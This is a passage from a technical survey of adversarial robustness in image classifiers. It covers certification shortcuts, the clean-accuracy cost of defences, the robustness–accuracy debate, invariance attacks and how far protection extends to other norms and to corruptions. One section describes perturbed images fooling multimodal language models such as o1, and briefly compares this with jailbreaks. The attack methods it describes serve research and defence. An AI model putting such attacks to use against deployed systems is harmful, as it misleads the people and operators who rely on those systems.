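Zargarbashi and colleagues make smoothing faster by weakening the guarantee. Before deployment, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. They then choose a threshold for the classifier's score on a single noisy copy, so that few images without a full certificate pass it. After deployment, the check takes one forward pass and the label still comes from a vote among 50 noisy copies, so each image needs 51 passes instead of 2,000.

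They allow at most 5% of received pictures to pass when an attack has changed their label. Since an attacker can also raise the score, the threshold must satisfy a stricter limit on the unaltered calibration images:

limit = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − radius / σ)

With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.50 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. The last is too low to confirm with 500 images. The faster check passes 56.11% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.14 and 29.01% at radius 0.50. The full certificate passes 54.65% at radius 0.50.

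The 5% is an average over all pictures, and the rate can be higher for a particular class. It is also a share of all pictures received, not just those that pass, so if 56% pass, up to about 9% of those could have a label that an attacker changed. That may be acceptable for auditing a large dataset, one of the paper's suggested uses, but not for a decision that has to be right each time.

### When the images change in kind

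A certified accuracy measured on one kind of image doesn't carry over to another. If a factory replaces its cameras or a hospital switches scanners, the new images don't come from the same source as the test images, and neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the theorem applies to them.

Run-time certificates remain valid, but they can be useless. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no label for bicycles, so it gives a photograph of one some other label, which may well stay the same throughout the region. Zargarbashi and colleagues' threshold is more fragile, because its guarantee depends on the calibration images resembling the ones received. They suggest recalibrating on a few recent images, which need no labels.

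Measuring certified accuracy again requires labels. By the formula above, about 600 newly labelled images are enough to estimate it to within five points. The guarantee still covers only changes within the radius, however closely the images in use match the test images.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report the clean accuracy of the defended network but not that of an undefended one. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with undefended networks. For 90 of them, he found a published accuracy for the same architecture, and for another 94 he used a related architecture. The table gives the gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the 90 exact matches.

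| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Mean gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 | 4.04 | 0.84 to 6.95 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 41 | 7.92 | 2.18 to 15.76 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 10 | 13.96 | 6.90 to 21.52 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | −0.39 to 20.51 |

In the same paper's detailed statistics, the CIFAR-10 gaps at 8/255 run from 2.18 to 15.76 points, so the 4.8 to 7.8 points given in a figure caption can't be the full range. The negative value for ImageNet comes from a defended model that slightly outperformed its undefended counterpart.

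These averages include many old models, so they overstate how much clean accuracy a defence loses now. They also depend on the baseline. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10, but RobustBench lists 94.78% for one. A defended network of this design from 2023, trained on 20 million generated images, has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 3.6 points below the first baseline and 2.3 below the second. But the undefended networks were trained without the generated images and might have done better with them, which would make the gap larger.

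Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 0% accuracy under attack. If a share q of pictures is attacked, the two networks are equally accurate overall when

94.78 × (1 − q) = 92.44 × (1 − q) + 67.31 × q

which gives q = 3.4%. Below that share, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and if an attacker's chosen error does ten times the damage of an ordinary one, the defence pays off much sooner.

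Training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy far more. The seven-layer network's clean accuracy falls from 91.27% with ordinary training to 53.69% with AD-CERT, which gives it 35.84% certified accuracy. If the ordinary network misclassifies every altered picture, the certified one is guaranteed to be more accurate overall only when attackers alter at least half of the pictures.

Mixing the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network can recover some of the clean accuracy lost to robust training. MixedNUTS, which does this, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. A robust network of the same design has 93.25% and 70.69% on its own, so mixing raises clean accuracy by about two points and lowers robust accuracy by about one.

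### Whether the loss is inevitable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the class in 95% of cases and its opposite in the rest. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean +η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

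If η is 3/√d, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can move the weak features of class +1 to where those of class −1 normally lie. This reduces the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average to less than 1%. With thousands of features, 2η is far too small to flip the strong feature.

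A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. To do better on unaltered inputs, it has to trust the weak features when the two kinds disagree. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones look negative. Without an attack, this happens when the class is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is true of 5% of that class. Under attack, it happens when the class is +1 and the strong feature is right, which is true of 95%. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, and the second is 19 times as common. Hence

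robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19%. More training data doesn't raise these limits, because they come from the task.

The usual objection is that the attack in this task changes the input's true class. With η = 3/√d, the weak features would lead an ideal observer to judge a typical attacked input of class +1 several million times more likely to belong to class −1, even counting the strong feature. This violates the condition that the true label stays the same throughout the region. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) similarly objects that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples. Mangal and colleagues add that two unaltered inputs in this task can be identical and still have different labels, so nobody should expect robustness there.

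Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the regions around real images overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm, or about 54/255. Two regions of radius 8/255 can only meet if their centres are within 16/255 of each other, so these regions do not overlap for training images of different classes. The same holds for MNIST and, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, for a dataset of house numbers and a subset of ImageNet classes.

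A perfect classifier provably exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. It labels each picture with the class of the nearest picture. A change of at most r leaves a cat picture within r of the cats and at least r from everything else, so the label stays right. For CIFAR-10 at the measured separation, r would be about 27/255, more than three times the usual radius.

This shows that the loss is avoidable in principle for these images, but the classifier in the proof needs every possible picture of each class, and nobody has such a collection. The separation is also an easy condition to meet, since a difference of 54 brightness levels in a single pixel value is enough. It applies to unaltered photographs, whereas some of the strongly attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues studied no longer fit their label. To be robust on those images, a classifier would have to keep a label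 that people would no longer give.

If a suitable classifier exists, the difficulty is finding it from limited data. In 2018, Schmidt and others analysed a simple task in which one training example is enough for good accuracy on unaltered inputs, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust methods they tried had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gaps.

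Wu and colleagues' results with generated images support this explanation, because clean and robust accuracy rose together, whereas under a strict trade-off one would have fallen. Tsipras and colleagues may still be right about the last few percentage points of accuracy. They suggest that ordinary networks outperform people on some benchmarks by using fragile features that people ignore. A robust network has to give up those features and loses the accuracy they provided.

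### What the law and technical standards ask

No major legal or technical standard sets a minimum robust accuracy. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples. It does not specify a norm, radius or type of evidence, so it does not require a certificate. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so customers will see a defended classifier's clean accuracy.

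ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which include the verifiers in this report. It covers how to choose and apply a method but leaves users to decide what result to require.

The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, provides a common vocabulary but sets no requirements. It classes adversarial examples as "evasion attacks", separate from poisoning, which tampers with training data, and from attacks on privacy. It discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences against evasion. Even perfect certified accuracy would not protect a classifier against poisoning or privacy attacks.

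A provider who cites a robustness figure under any of these documents should therefore state the norm, the radius, the test images and either the proof method or the attacks. Without these details, an assessor can't tell 74% under AutoAttack from 74% under a weak attack.

### Image-and-text models and computation at run time

Small perturbations still mislead the large models that accept both pictures and text, which now do much of the work that once needed a dedicated classifier. Attack-Bard is a set of 200 photographs that researchers altered by up to 16/255, using other models as stand-ins for commercial ones. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which these pictures fooled a vision version of OpenAI's o1 in 46% of cases. The attacker had no access to o1's weights, so a white-box attack would probably succeed more often.

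o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers can let it reason for longer. For several attacks that used text, more reasoning brought the success rate close to zero. For the altered pictures, the largest amount of reasoning shown only reduced it from 46% to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can already interpret the altered picture. They tested five models on Attack-Bard, with and without written reasoning. One was FARE, a version of LLaVA whose image encoder had brief adversarial training at 2/255. Another, Delta2, had adversarial training throughout, at 8/255. The other three had no adversarial training.

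| Model | Clean | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The LLaVA models chose among 30 labels and the two larger models among 1,000, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. Within each row, though, the two largest models lose more than half of their accuracy under attack and Delta2 loses none, so a model's size evidently does not make up for a lack of adversarial training. When the models answer without reasoning, Delta2 is also 7.5 points less accurate than plain LLaVA on unaltered pictures, a loss similar to the one Bunzel found for classifiers.

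The evidence about reasoning is weaker. McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only the adversarially trained models, because only their gains under attack pass a strict significance test. But plain LLaVA gained 6.5 points and the adversarially trained FARE gained 9.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion weights, provides stronger evidence. Thousands of extra words of reasoning per picture made it little more robust until the team had adversarially trained its image encoder.

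They also ran white-box attacks with a radius of 64/255, large enough to change what parts of a picture show. To add computation, they repeated an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal. With five repetitions, the average number of PGD steps needed to fool Delta2 rose from 25 to 63, but for plain LLaVA it rose only from 6 to 7. The extra steps mean more work for the attacker, but the attacks still succeeded. None of the experiments provides a certificate, and the results may not hold for the newest commercial models, since the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

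## Why this is held to be the easiest robustness target

Many researchers regard small L-infinity changes as the easiest attack to defend against, yet the leading CIFAR-10 classifier still mislabels about a quarter of the test images under attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) report in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the problem as a toy that would make defences easy to test, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow is also a co-author of the 2018 paper, so the account is first-hand. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls the L-infinity limit useful for basic research but "not the real game".

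Mądry and colleagues aimed at a security guarantee against every attacker who stays within the limit on pixel changes. After reaching 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, they concluded that secure networks were "within reach". But they called this kind of robustness a stepping stone and left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

Carlini and colleagues call the limit highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats, but still a useful exercise because it is precise. They give three reasons to test a classifier this way: to stop attackers, to find its worst-case behaviour, and to measure how far machines are from people. Only the first concerns security. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, again use the word "toy" and describe the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. Carlini and Goodfellow each co-wrote several of these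 papers, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The case for calling this the easiest target has five premises:

- A formula defines the allowed images, so nobody has to judge them one by one.
- The defender knows the limit before training begins.
- The true label stays the same throughout the perturbation region.
- The region is a box, which simplifies both attacks and proofs.
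- A classifier as robust as a person would have to pass this test too.

### A limit that a program can check

A program can check whether an attacked image is within 8/255 of the original, and it can take the correct label from the dataset. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, because every image within that distance gets the original's label.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a contest in which a classifier must tell birds from bicycles or abstain. Attackers may submit any picture that unambiguously shows one or the other, and a single confident mistake breaks the defence. This is closer to what users want than resistance to tiny pixel changes, but without a limit on those changes to ensure that the correct label stays the same, people must check what the image shows in every successful attack.

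Language models are harder still to test. Rando and colleagues point out that no formula defines a harmful answer, so researchers often use another language model to judge answers. That model is less reliable than a person, and an attacker may be able to fool it too.

The formula still depends partly on human judgement, since someone has to choose the norm and the radius. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* calls the L-infinity norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice. People also notice how many pixels have changed, which this norm does not measure.

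No simple formula for the distance between two pictures can match human judgement everywhere. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves this by supposing a perfect measure that always places two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify everything, because each new picture could take the label of the nearest example. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as the classification task itself.

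Knowing the limit in advance helps the defender a great deal, because adversarial training can draw its attacks from the same region the tester will use, and a verifier has a definite statement to prove. The defender still doesn't know which attack will come. Gilmer and colleagues describe the usual rules as requiring the defender to build the classifier first and then withstand every attack within the limit. Outside a benchmark, an attacker doesn't have to stay within the limit.

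### Images that change class inside the region

An invariance attack is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. It changes an image, within the allowed radius, so that people would label it differently but the classifier's output stays the same. If such images exist, the true label is not constant within the radius, and a classifier that is robust there misclassifies them.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for small pixel changes that alter which digit a person sees. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which classifiers had become strongly robust. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits to find the closest match, then used that match to guide a change within the allowed radius. One team member also edited 50 digits by hand in a program that enforced the limit.

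Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label. This never happened with unaltered digits.

| L-infinity radius | Automated changes that succeeded | Hand edits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The team ran these images through a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images for that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof correctly guaranteed that the classifier's label would not change, but for many of these images the label should have changed.

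These numbers also undermine the premise that a classifier as robust as a person would pass the test. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would fail wherever an edit changed the human label. On the hand-edited digits, its robust accuracy could be at most 74% at the usual radius of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. Current classifiers have a certified accuracy of 94% at 0.3, so they keep their labels more often than people do. The 74% estimate comes from only 50 digits, but a 20-point gap is too large to be chance.

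Training for robustness seems to make the problem worse. Among the images that people labeled differently after changes of radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% and an adversarially trained one on none. In a separate series of networks, agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even training at radii below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. Still, the ordinary network disagreed with people on two thirds of the images, so adversarial training is not the only cause.

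Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried to train for both kinds of robustness in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They made 500 digits with the automated method, asked ten people to label them, and added them to the training data for a small MNIST network. They then measured how often the network agreed with people on 100 hand-edited digits from the earlier study, and how accurate it was under PGD on another 100 images.

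| Training | Under PGD at 0.3 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Attacked images | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Attacked images, then relabelled digits | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gives a better compromise than training on one after the other. It still loses about ten points of robustness to PGD, and the resulting network agrees with people less than the ordinary network does.

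A classifier can ignore changes that matter and still do well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small artificial task. Each input has a defining feature, +1/2 or −1/2, that determines the true class, and an incidental feature, +1 or −1. In general the incidental feature has almost nothing to do with the class, but suppose that in a tidied dataset it matches the class 95% of the time. A change of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the defining feature but not of the incidental one. A classifier that uses only the incidental feature therefore scores 95% even when each feature can be changed by up to 0.99, although a change just over 1/2 is enough to alter the true class.

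MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a simple feature such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, though it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made defended networks agree more with people, but still less than an undefended network did.

For photographs, the customary radii are further below the size of change that misleads people. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. In other studies, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. These changes are three or four times the customary radii. Some defences have nevertheless aimed at 32/255, where the premise that the correct label stays the same clearly fails.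 At 8/255 it holds for most CIFAR-10 images, although Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a tenth no longer fit their label under strong attack.

### Whether real attackers keep to small changes

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the standard rules describe hardly any real attacker. They looked for a product or service in which an attacker would have to make changes too small to notice, and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind visible changes. Drivers can avoid traffic cameras by spraying their number plates to overexpose the photograph. An attacker can make cars miss a stop sign by knocking it over, which works on every classifier and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

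Even an attacker who prefers digital changes doesn't have to keep them small. Gilmer and colleagues drew randomly placed lines across MNIST digits and needed a median of six tries to fool Mądry and colleagues' network, while the digits remained readable.

An attacker who can choose the picture may not have to change anything. In the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, then keeps submitting that one. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculates that against a classifier with a 2% error rate, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake, so about 9,950 of 10,000 submissions succeed.

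Robust accuracy assumes the worst change to each picture but averages over pictures, so it does not measure this danger. Adversarial training can make the attack slightly easier. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier has 93.68% clean accuracy, so an attacker trying unaltered pictures would find a mistake after about 16 on average, compared with 19 for the undefended network on RobustBench.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in realistic settings too. This follows logically when the attacker can upload image files. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the image's content can also make small changes, so the classifier cannot do better against this attacker than against one limited to small changes. The argument assumes that no change within the allowed radius alters the content, so it depends on the choice of radius.

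The reply is weaker when the attacker can only put stickers on a road sign and cannot control individual pixel values. A defence against stickers could work well and still fail the standard test. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar example of a spam filter designed to withstand deliberate misspellings. It was not secure in the worst case, but it stopped a trick spammers were using at the time. Failing the standard test is therefore a good reason to reject a claim of general robustness, but not to reject every defence with a narrower purpose.

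### Easier shapes and easier attackers

In the L-infinity region, each pixel value has its own limits, independent of the others. PGD can therefore clip one number at a time, and the sign of the gradient is enough to choose the best direction for each pixel. Interval bound propagation can start from the exact limits of every pixel value.

In an L2 region, all the pixels share one budget, so a large change to one leaves less for the rest. An attack that exceeds the budget must shrink the whole change and also keep every value between 0 and 1. Simple intervals fit this region badly because a radius of 0.5 allows any single value to change by 0.5, so the smallest box around the region lets every value change by that much at once.

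The L-infinity box loses its advantage and becomes the harder shape to certify with randomised smoothing and most Lipschitz-bounded networks. These methods can certify full-size photographs, but their guarantees are for L2 distance and shrink when converted to L-infinity.

L2 targets can also be less demanding. The usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a third of the L2 size of the largest change allowed by the box at 8/255. The defended networks in Bunzel's survey lost about half as much clean accuracy at the L2 target as at the box target.

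However, an L2 bound is worse at preserving the label. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, a change with an L2 size of at most 4.5. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.16 also has an L2 size of about 4.5, but leaves the digit readable. The two changes differ in L-infinity size, because redrawing a stroke takes large changes to individual pixels.

The same conflict arises with photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet picture took an L2 change of 19, and random noise of that size was imperceptible. No classifier can keep the same label under every change of that size and also distinguish the goldfinch from the pineapple. The ImageNet certificates of Cohen and colleagues and of LipNeXt reach an L2 radius of 3 at most, so this is not yet a practical limit.

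Random noise is an easier target than any of these because, as Carlini and colleagues note, a few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to measure average accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing on strong noise as a step towards withstanding real attackers, but good average results do not rule out a successful attack. They cite an artificial dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the network's error rate was below one in 100 million.

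Some researchers have argued that stopping jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful output, should be easier than stopping adversarial images. They reason that an image classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat, while a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a harmful answer can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Attacks are also harder to search for in text, because gradient methods work poorly on words, and people still find better attacks than programs do. For image classifiers, automated attacks are stronger than human ones, so a tester can run them on thousands of pictures without human help.

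Small L-infinity changes are among the easiest worst-case attacks to define and test, but that does not make them easy to withstand. Calling them a "toy problem" tends to obscure this difference.

### What "achievable" means

"Achievable" can mean merely that a robust classifier exists. The distances Yang and colleagues measured suggest that one does for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They do not show that training can find it, and Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that accuracy under attack will plateau at around 90%.

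Whether current methods have achieved the target depends on the dataset, the radius and the standard of success.

| Standard of success | MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack close to clean accuracy | Nearly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Proofs for nearly all images | Nearly met | Far off | Far off |
| No mistake that an attacker can find and repeat | Far off | Far off | Far off |

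On MNIST at radius 0.1, certified accuracy is within one point of clean accuracy. At 0.3 it is within five points, but the hand-edited digits suggest that this radius is too large. A classifier with certified accuracy closer to 100% at 0.3 would have to disagree with people more often, so closing the remaining gap would not make its vision more human-like.

Mądry and colleagues' claim that secure networks were within reach has not held up on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their definition of perfect robustness requires a loss close to zero for every allowed perturbation. Accuracy under attack has risen from 46% to about 74%, which removes roughly half of the errors, but it is still 20 points below the same network's clean accuracy. Proofs cover only about 40% of the images. The best ImageNet classifier has a similar gap of about 17 points, and the certificates for full-size photographs only cover perturbations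 well below 4/255.

The last row gives the standard a security engineer would apply if attackers could choose their own pictures and try as often as they liked. Even the MNIST classifier with 99.25% clean accuracy misclassifies about one in 133 unaltered digits. Goodfellow calculates that the error rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for an attacker with 10,000 tries to succeed only 5% of the time. He thinks many tasks are too ambiguous for any classifier to reach that rate, and suggests classifiers that keep changing after deployment, so that an attacker cannot reuse a mistake.

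## Checking whether the protection extends to other changes

Adversarial training and certified training both prepare a classifier for one kind of change at one radius. An attacker may choose another kind, and fog or a tilted camera causes changes that aren't defined by a norm.

An L-infinity proof also covers some changes measured in other norms. A change whose L2 or L1 size is at most r cannot move any pixel value by more than r, so a proof at 8/255 covers every L2 and L1 change up to 0.031. The usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large. Any protection beyond this overlap depends on what the network happened to learn, and researchers have to measure it by attacking the network.

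### A larger radius

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million weights, at radius 4/255, then tested it with AutoAttack at four radii.

| Radius | None | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

L-infinity training clearly helps here, and the protection fades gradually beyond the training radius. Training the network for 25 more epochs at 8/255 raised accuracy at that radius by less than three points, to 33.2%, and lowered clean accuracy by more than four points, to 71.7%. A longer run might have done better.

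In McDonald and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the Delta2 model, trained at 8/255, also held up on pictures altered by up to 16/255. This test was much weaker than AutoAttack because the changes were designed to fool other models.

### L2 and L1 changes

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, half the usual radius, and then attacked it with L1 changes of size up to 7.84. An L1 change of that size can move almost eight pixel values from zero to their maximum, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65/255 each. Under the L1 attacks, the network kept 16.4% accuracy on 1,000 test images, compared with 0% for an undefended one. Its accuracy under L-infinity attacks was 71.0%. Protection carried over much better in the other direction. The same design trained on L1 attacks kept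 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L-infinity attacks.

On MNIST, L-infinity training at radius 0.3 gave almost no protection against changes measured in the other norms. Under L2 changes of size 2, accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network. Under L1 changes of size 10, it was 12.1%, compared with 12.4% for the undefended network.

Tramèr and Boneh found the reason in the network's first layer, which had learned to compute

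output = relu(a × (pixel value − 0.3)), with a positive constant a

Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, with value 0. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above the threshold, so this unit's output stays at zero. An L2 attacker can spend the whole budget on a few pixels and raise them well above the threshold.

The threshold also masks the gradient, because a black pixel's value can rise slightly without changing the output. Under the L2 limit, the network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels the classifier returns. A tester who relied on PGD would have wrongly concluded that L-infinity training gives strong L2 robustness.

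On ImageNet, how well the protection extends to other changes depends heavily on the network's design. Singh and colleagues took networks trained at an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and attacked them with L2 changes of size 2 and L1 changes of size 75.

| Network | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
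| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

ConvNeXt normally begins by cutting the picture into blocks of four by four pixels. A convolutional stem replaces that step with two small convolutions. This change raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy against L-infinity changes by less than a point, but raised its accuracy against changes measured in each of the other norms by about ten points. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open.

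A gain in L-infinity accuracy can also come with a loss in L2 and L1 accuracy. When the team added strong data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training pictures) to plain ConvNeXt-T, L-infinity accuracy rose by 4.9 points, while L2 accuracy fell by 4.3 and L1 accuracy by 4.0. An L-infinity leaderboard would show only the gain. The comparison doesn't include an undefended network at these L2 and L1 radii, so we can't tell from it how much of the protection comes from adversarial training.

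### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated small images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image, and counted an image as robust only if the classifier labelled every version correctly.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
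|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L-infinity attacks | 98.65% | 88.02% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity attacks | 80.21% | 58.33% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training made almost no difference. Tramèr and Boneh found the same, with 5.9% for their undefended network and about 9% for the defended one. On MNIST, the training did real harm, nearly all of it from shifts.

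The protection doesn't carry over because even a slight shift takes the picture far outside the perturbation region. When a sharp edge moves by one pixel, some pixel values change by almost the full brightness range. The harm on MNIST is harder to explain. Tramèr and Boneh use a simplified task to suggest one mechanism. In that task, a network can resist L-infinity changes only by relying on one strong feature at a known position. A shift moves that feature among the weak ones, where the network no longer detects it.

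Testers cannot use PGD here, because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes and a gradient attack gets stuck on a low peak. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still 62.69% accurate after 200 gradient steps, but only 20.13% accurate against the worst of ten random tries. A grid search works because an attacker has only three numbers to choose, and it doesn't require knowing the network's weights.

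An attacker can also combine L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues did this, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

### Noise, blur and fog

Corruptions are changes that occur without an attacker, such as camera noise, blur, fog and low contrast. ImageNet-C is the standard collection of ImageNet test pictures altered in these ways. RobustBench ranks classifiers on separate corruption leaderboards by their average accuracy over all corruption types and strengths (Croce et al.).

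That average can hide opposite effects. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) report that adversarial training improves accuracy on all the noise corruptions and many of the blurs but lowers it on fog and reduced contrast. Under the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

Their explanation treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry edges and fine texture. Random noise has much of its strength at high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

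To find out which frequencies a network depends on, researchers add a single wave pattern to the test images and measure the error. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), which summarises two such studies, ordinary networks are sensitive to everything except low frequencies, while adversarially trained ones are sensitive to low frequencies. This also fits the effect of blur, which removes high-frequency detail and so does less harm to a network that makes little use of it.

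L-infinity training probably has this effect because most of the signal in a natural picture is in its low frequencies. Fine detail is faint, and a change of 8/255 can mask it, so a network that must withstand such changes has to rely on broad shapes.

Low contrast may do further harm because adversarial training teaches a network to put little weight on edges that an attacker can erase. Suppose an edge separates brightness levels 100 and 180. Cutting the contrast to a fifth shrinks the difference from 80 levels to 16. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 can then erase the edge by raising the darker side 8 levels and lowering the brighter side 8 levels.

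Disturbing the low frequencies during training doesn't solve the problem. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that Yin and colleagues tried this, and that it even lowered accuracy on fog. Natural pictures consist mostly of low-frequency waves, so random changes to those waves produce training pictures that no longer resemble real ones. Training a network to ignore high frequencies considerably reduces accuracy on clean images.

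### Attacks held back from training

A defender may not know which attack to expect. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. One makes L1 changes and another warps the picture elastically. The JPEG attack alters a compressed image's coefficients. Fog, Snow and Gabor add haze, flakes and striped noise, respectively, in patterns the attacker tunes to cause errors. Light snow tuned this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

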